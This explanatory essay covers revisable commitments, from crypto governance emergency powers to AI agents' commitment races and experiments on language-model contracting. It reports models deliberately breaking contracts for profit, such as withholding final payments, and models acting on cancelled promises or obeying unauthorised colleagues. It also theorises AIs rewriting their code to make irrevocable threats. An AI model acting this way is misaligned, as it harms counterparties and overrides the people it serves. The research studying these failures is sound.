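On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a platform on the Solana blockchain (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana*). They had already obtained approved transactions that gave them administrative powers. According to Halborn's *Explained* (2026), Drift's security council had removed its timelocks a few days before the theft and begun requiring only two of five signatures. The thieves made the platform accept a token with an artificial price of $1 as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits, and emptied the accounts in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes. A timelock would have given the council time to cancel these changes, provided someone was watching the queue.

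In the other case, someone stole $292 million that month from Kelp DAO, another crypto project, and held about $71 million of it in ether, Ethereum's currency, on Arbitrum (The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026)). A delay would have helped the thief, who could have moved the money with 13 days' notice of a freeze.

Arbitrum's security council, which has twelve elected members, may skip the delay in an emergency. It used that power late on 20 April to freeze stolen ether, with information from law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced a core contract with a version that could send transactions in the thief's name, used it to move the ether to a frozen address, and restored the original contract,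 all in one step.

Users on Arbitrum's forum mostly praised the rescue, but several pointed out that the council could use the same method on anyone's money and had published no criteria for doing so. Releasing the ether requires the slow procedure. In a preliminary vote in May, token holders backed a release to help cover the losses, with 90.96 percent in favour, but a further vote of at least two weeks and more waiting periods had to follow (Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*). A court had meanwhile restricted any transfer because people with earlier judgments against North Korea claimed the money (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026)).

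### Quick repair against protected exit

Software faults create the same conflict. Announcing a repair 30 days ahead tells attackers where the fault is, but developers who can repair it at once can also make any other change at once, so users have to trust them.

L2BEAT's Stage 2 rules allow an instant upgrade only for a fault that the software itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Anyone can check the trigger for this contingent exit from the delay, so it avoids Sandholm and Lesser's objection about events that only one side can see. But it covers few emergencies. The Kelp theft, for example, did not involve a detectable fault in Arbitrum's own system, so a council bound by Stage 2 rules could not have frozen the money.

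In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) argues that networks should not give up the council's override too early. If the code has a 5 percent chance each year of a disastrous fault, which a council could usually repair in time, and the council has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted or hacked, users are safer with the override. Once testing has cut the chance of a fault well below 1 percent, the council becomes the greater danger.

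Designers can also give a council less power. The ENS DAO, which governs a naming system on Ethereum, has an eight-member council that can only cancel malicious proposals, and needs four signatures to do so. Such a council uses a delay instead of bypassing it. Other networks let a small group pause the system but not change it. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* suggests making such pauses expire automatically, which amounts to a sunset provision on an emergency power. The exit window then has to be longer than the pause, because users with seven days to leave have only two if the operator can pause withdrawals for five.

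## Revisable commitments between AI agents

The parties to a leveled commitment contract agree on how each can withdraw before either is bound, but AI agents may bind themselves before they have agreed on anything. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that want the same resource. Each can delegate bargaining to a successor that will demand 60 percent of the resource and cannot back down, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both delegate before they can check, they will be locked into demands totaling 120 percent.

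### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a contest in which each party rushes to commit first, so both may end up committed to incompatible demands. He expects this among agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, regardless of how the threat arose, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. The first party to become unable to back down therefore gets the better deal.

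Suppose two AI agents are dividing a resource worth 100 points. If neither locks in a demand, they split it equally. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other sees this and takes 40. If both lock in 60, they fight, and each ends up with 10. Locking in therefore gains an agent 10 points if the other doesn't and loses it 30 if the other does, so it is worthwhile whenever the other is less than 25 percent likely to lock in. If each locks in with 25 percent probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They then fight one time in 16, and each averages 47.5 points instead of the 50 it would get from an equal split.

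AIs with good intentions may still clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely, then meet years later and find that they define it differently. Suppose, for example, that A and B must divide 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule for dividing gains, maximises the product of the two shares and gives each AI 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If each AI has adopted the rule that gives it more, each sees the other's demand as bullying and is already committed to punishing it.

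One objection is that capable AIs would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before thinking, because an agent that stops to think may find that the other has already committed. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that an AI, unlike a person, could alter its code to make a drastic commitment and prove that it had done so. He was not certain that the problem would be serious, and his argument comes from game theory rather than from observing AI systems.

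### Demands that an agent can take back

With a contingent exit, each AI would demand 60 percent but back down if it verified that the other had made an incompatible demand. This does not solve the problem, because the other AI could exploit the exit by making a high demand on purpose, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out. In the example, an AI that faces a revocable demand gets 60 points by locking in an irrevocable one and only 50 by agreeing to an equal split, so each AI has an incentive to be the one without an exit.

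An exit penalty does not remove this incentive. An AI that must give the other 5 points for backing down will still back down, because it gets 35 points instead of 10, and the other gets 65. In Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape with a penalty, domestic lobbies press a government to leave, and its trading partner loses when it gives in. In a commitment race, the other AI creates the pressure and gains from the exit.

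Under the Boomerang protocol, a proposed set of rules for making commitments, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed wait, at its freeze time. Agents publish their commitments on shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain, which records the time of each. Before the freeze time, the agent submits a final decision to keep or revert its commitment. The decision is submitted as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can read but anyone can later check against the original, and the agent reveals it after the freeze time. The agent that published later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's decision. The earlier agent may make its decision depend on the later agent's only if the later agent offers this, for instance to exchange both demands for a deal that is better for both.

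Suppose A publishes a demand for 60 at second 1, B publishes the same demand at second 2 without having seen A's, and the wait is one minute. Both have time to notice the clash. B can decide to revert unless A does, and A can keep its demand, so A gets 60, B gets 40 and they don't fight. The wait helps by giving the agents information, as the inquiries before a war were meant to, rather than by letting anger pass.

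B could still refuse to revert and hope that A gives way. The protocol makes this less tempting because B cannot prove its decision in time to pressure A. Anyone who learns a final decision before the freeze time may cancel the commitment, so showing A the decision would let A cancel it. But B could announce its decision and have a trusted intermediary submit the hash, or bind itself outside the system. It might also have a reputation for never reverting. The protocol may prevent the fight, but it still rewards speed because the agent that publishes first gets the larger share, even if everyone follows the rules.

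Agents that can read each other's code could make commitments with built-in escape clauses. A program might cooperate if the other program is identical to it and refuse otherwise, so a cheat could not exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. In its example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country could safely admit them if the other side's commitment ruled out exploiting that weak point.

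DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such abilities can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include ones with no waste, but in the example they also include both 60–40 and 40–60, so the agents still have to settle which of them gets more. The paper described these abilities as beyond the systems of the time.

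A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash between agents' demands less destructive without changing the demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines it informally as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. One form is a renegotiation program, which makes the agent's usual demand but adds a fallback. If both agents use such programs and their demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome. If the proposals match, the agents switch to that outcome, even if they disagree about what is fair. For example, two agents might still struggle for control, but without setting off a doomsday device.

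But a milder clash also makes a high demand less risky. Suppose the two AIs arrange for a clash to leave each with 30 points instead of 10. If each still locks in a high demand a quarter of the time, its average rises from 47.5 to 48.75. But locking in is now worthwhile as long as the other is less than 50 percent likely to do it. If each locks in half the time, they clash one time in four and their average falls to 45, below the original 47.5.

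The center recognises this as a form of moral hazard. It expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only from partners whose demands do not rise because of it. One test is whether an agent would make the same demand if its partner refused to take part. A stricter test is whether the agent would have made the same demand if it had never expected the partner to take part. This is harder to apply, because that expectation may have influenced decisions about the agent's design years earlier. The center leaves open which test agents would need.

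### How language models treat contracts

Experiments with language models concern ordinary contracts rather than commitment races. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents ContractSim, a simulation in which one model plays a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and another plays a caterer. The two negotiate a written contract for up to 50 rounds, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In the harder versions, prices vary, food spoils and orders arrive short, and only the caterer can see when these things happen.

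Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. None of their contracts included a contingency clause for spoiled ingredients or short deliveries, although the models were free to add one. About 15 percent of the contracts left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal.

To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave each model ready-made contracts and paired it with a program that complied until the other side broke the contract. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. Gemini was the most reliable as a caterer. GPT-5.6 Sol was the least reliable as a customer, usually withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Backward induction predicts this for a contract with a known end, since the caterer could no longer retaliate. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged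 366 points as a customer, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract.

The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard. Contingency clauses did not help either. The clauses let a caterer replace a missing dish, deliver it later or accept a smaller payment. They address an inability to perform, but a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 percent of customer breaches as deliberate. A customer that keeps the last payment because nobody can make it pay has no use for a clause about spoiled basil. (Some contracts also let the victim of a breach stop dealing with the other side, which is no threat after the final delivery.)

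Caterers' breaches were more mixed, with 55.6 percent deliberate. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. It acted like the seller in the theory of efficient breach, except that it owed no damages and so had no reason to consider the customer's loss.

Instructions had more effect than contingency clauses. When the prompt prohibited breaking the contract first or described institutional incentives such as repeated dealings, the models broke it first in 2.8 to 13.1 percent of games. Their earnings fell, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from breach. Caterers earned much less than the program that complied by default, so the instructions made them more reliable but not good at running the contract.

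ContractSim did not let the parties communicate or renegotiate after signing. Claude's caterer could deliver at a loss or break the contract, but it could not ask for a higher price. The breach rates therefore don't show what models would do if they had a lawful way to revise a bad bargain.

However, permission to renegotiate might not be enough. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide shared resources over four rounds, talking before each one. The models often stuck to early proposals and lost track of what they had agreed. Pairs of Qwen 3.5 models with fully compatible goals repeated a poor division in 31 of 51 cases, but in only 5 of 24 when one model's memory was wiped between rounds. The sample is small, but it suggests that a review clause could fail because agents renew the old terms.

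### When code enforces the contract

Software can also rule out some breaches. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game in which two players cross coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player has only one of the two main colours, so it may need the other's help. The players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but without a contract they can refuse when the time comes. Across six mostly older models, including GPT-4.1, players broke an average of 32 percent of these promises.

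In one version, the players negotiated a contract for particular squares, and software made the payments automatically. Their combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's average score was 68 percent higher than without a contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

Contracts left in ordinary language did worse. A separate model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next step. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 46 percent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with the automatic one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, often slightly too few. Players with ordinary-language contracts then treated the incomplete agreement as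 if it were complete, proposing fewer than half as many additional deals and usually citing the contract as their reason for refusing one.

The game favours strict enforcement because both players can see the whole board and nothing unexpected happens. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may work less well when the parties cannot foresee every outcome. Their contracts had no exit clauses, and they left renegotiation and penalties for breach to future work.

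### What rests on analogy

Neither contract experiment let a model pay to leave a contract, so the case for decommitment penalties between language-model agents rests on the mathematics of leveled commitment and on what governments and firms do. ContractSim offers some indirect support, since models that deliberately break contracts for profit might also respond to a charge for breaking them. But a charge can also weaken a sense of obligation, as fines seem to have done among parents at the Haifa day-care centres. It is unclear from these experiments whether models trained on human writing would react like those parents or like the profit-seeking agents in the theory.

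The analogy with self-enforcing treaties has another weakness. A government that breaks its word will have to deal with the same partners again, but an AI agent may exist for only one task. Wyse and colleagues note that agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs, though the company that runs an agent could have that reputation instead. ContractSim found fewer breaches when the prompt mentioned repeated dealings, but it tested the effect of an instruction, not of a real history with the same partner.

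The idea of commitment races rests almost entirely on theory and on comparisons with human standoffs. The contract experiments show that models will exploit a partner who cannot retaliate, but the models in those experiments could not make irrevocable commitments before negotiating.

### Who may release a promise

An exit can also fail because an agent lets the wrong person use it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using 1,440 simulated office conversations and six models. In a typical conversation, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Somebody then cancels the request, and the agenda is later announced as final. Under the study's rule, only Alice, someone she has named or someone the office's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, so her manager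 cannot do so by default.

The models made two opposite errors. Some kept a promise after being validly released from it. When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, acknowledged the message and then booked the room anyway in 69 percent of cases. Larger models tended to drop a promise no matter who cancelled it. When given no policy on cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of cases where a colleague of Alice's cancelled directly, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 percent. If Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague at least two thirds of the time.

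These errors need different remedies. A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a promise made the larger models much more likely to check with Alice, but it did not stop the small models from acting on cancelled promises. Reminding a model that it owed Alice the promise could make the second error worse, because the reminder still listed the promise as open after she had cancelled it. The model also needed a record of whether the promise was still in force.

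Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. In four of them, the ledger nearly eliminated bookings made after a valid release. Without the policy, however, the models recorded 42 to 85 percent of unauthorised cancellations as valid, and then acted on those mistaken entries. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 percent. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, too little to rule out chance.

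The researchers scripted the conversations and chose the rule about standing. A real office might have a different rule, such as letting a manager cancel a room booking. The results still show that an agent needs to know who can use an exit and whether someone already has.

### Contracts an agent cannot break

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes controlling an AI agent's actions instead of relying on its judgment. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action that the contract covers, such as a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract's terms. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the parties can trust a small checking program without trusting the agent.

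In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the fee. It starts this process early enough to finish by the deadline.

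Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a contract of this kind ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays out because the agent met the goal, or it terminates on the agreed terms. The proof holds even if the agent is dishonest, but it assumes that the Airlock describes the outside world accurately, so a booking service that sends false confirmations could still defeat the contract's purpose.

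Strict enforcement makes the choice of exits more important. A person in a bad contract can ask the other side for leniency, or break the contract and pay damages. Inside the Airlock, an exit that the parties forgot to write may not exist. If the consulate grants the visa on day 31, the agency loses its whole fee, even though a human client might have allowed two more days. If a parent falls ill on day 3, the family has no right to cancel, so the agent can keep booking hotels. The parties could add terms that let them extend the deadline by mutual consent and let the family cancel for a fee that rises as the work proceeds.

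Revisable commitments between AI agents need triggers that software can check. A date or a visa decision is easy to check, but a fundamental change of circumstances is not. The parties can appoint an expert in advance, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as final. This would allow less precise exit conditions, but one side might choose its evidence to sway the expert, much as Ciliberto and colleagues expect hotels to write descriptions that earn a better rating.

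Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical tests to future work, including whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether contracts capture what the parties meant. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match, and the Airlock would enforce it as written. The researchers also warn that credible commitments can strengthen threats. If two AIs could each make an irrevocable demand for 60 percent, the software would prevent either from backing down. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest that some contracts should need additional approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them.
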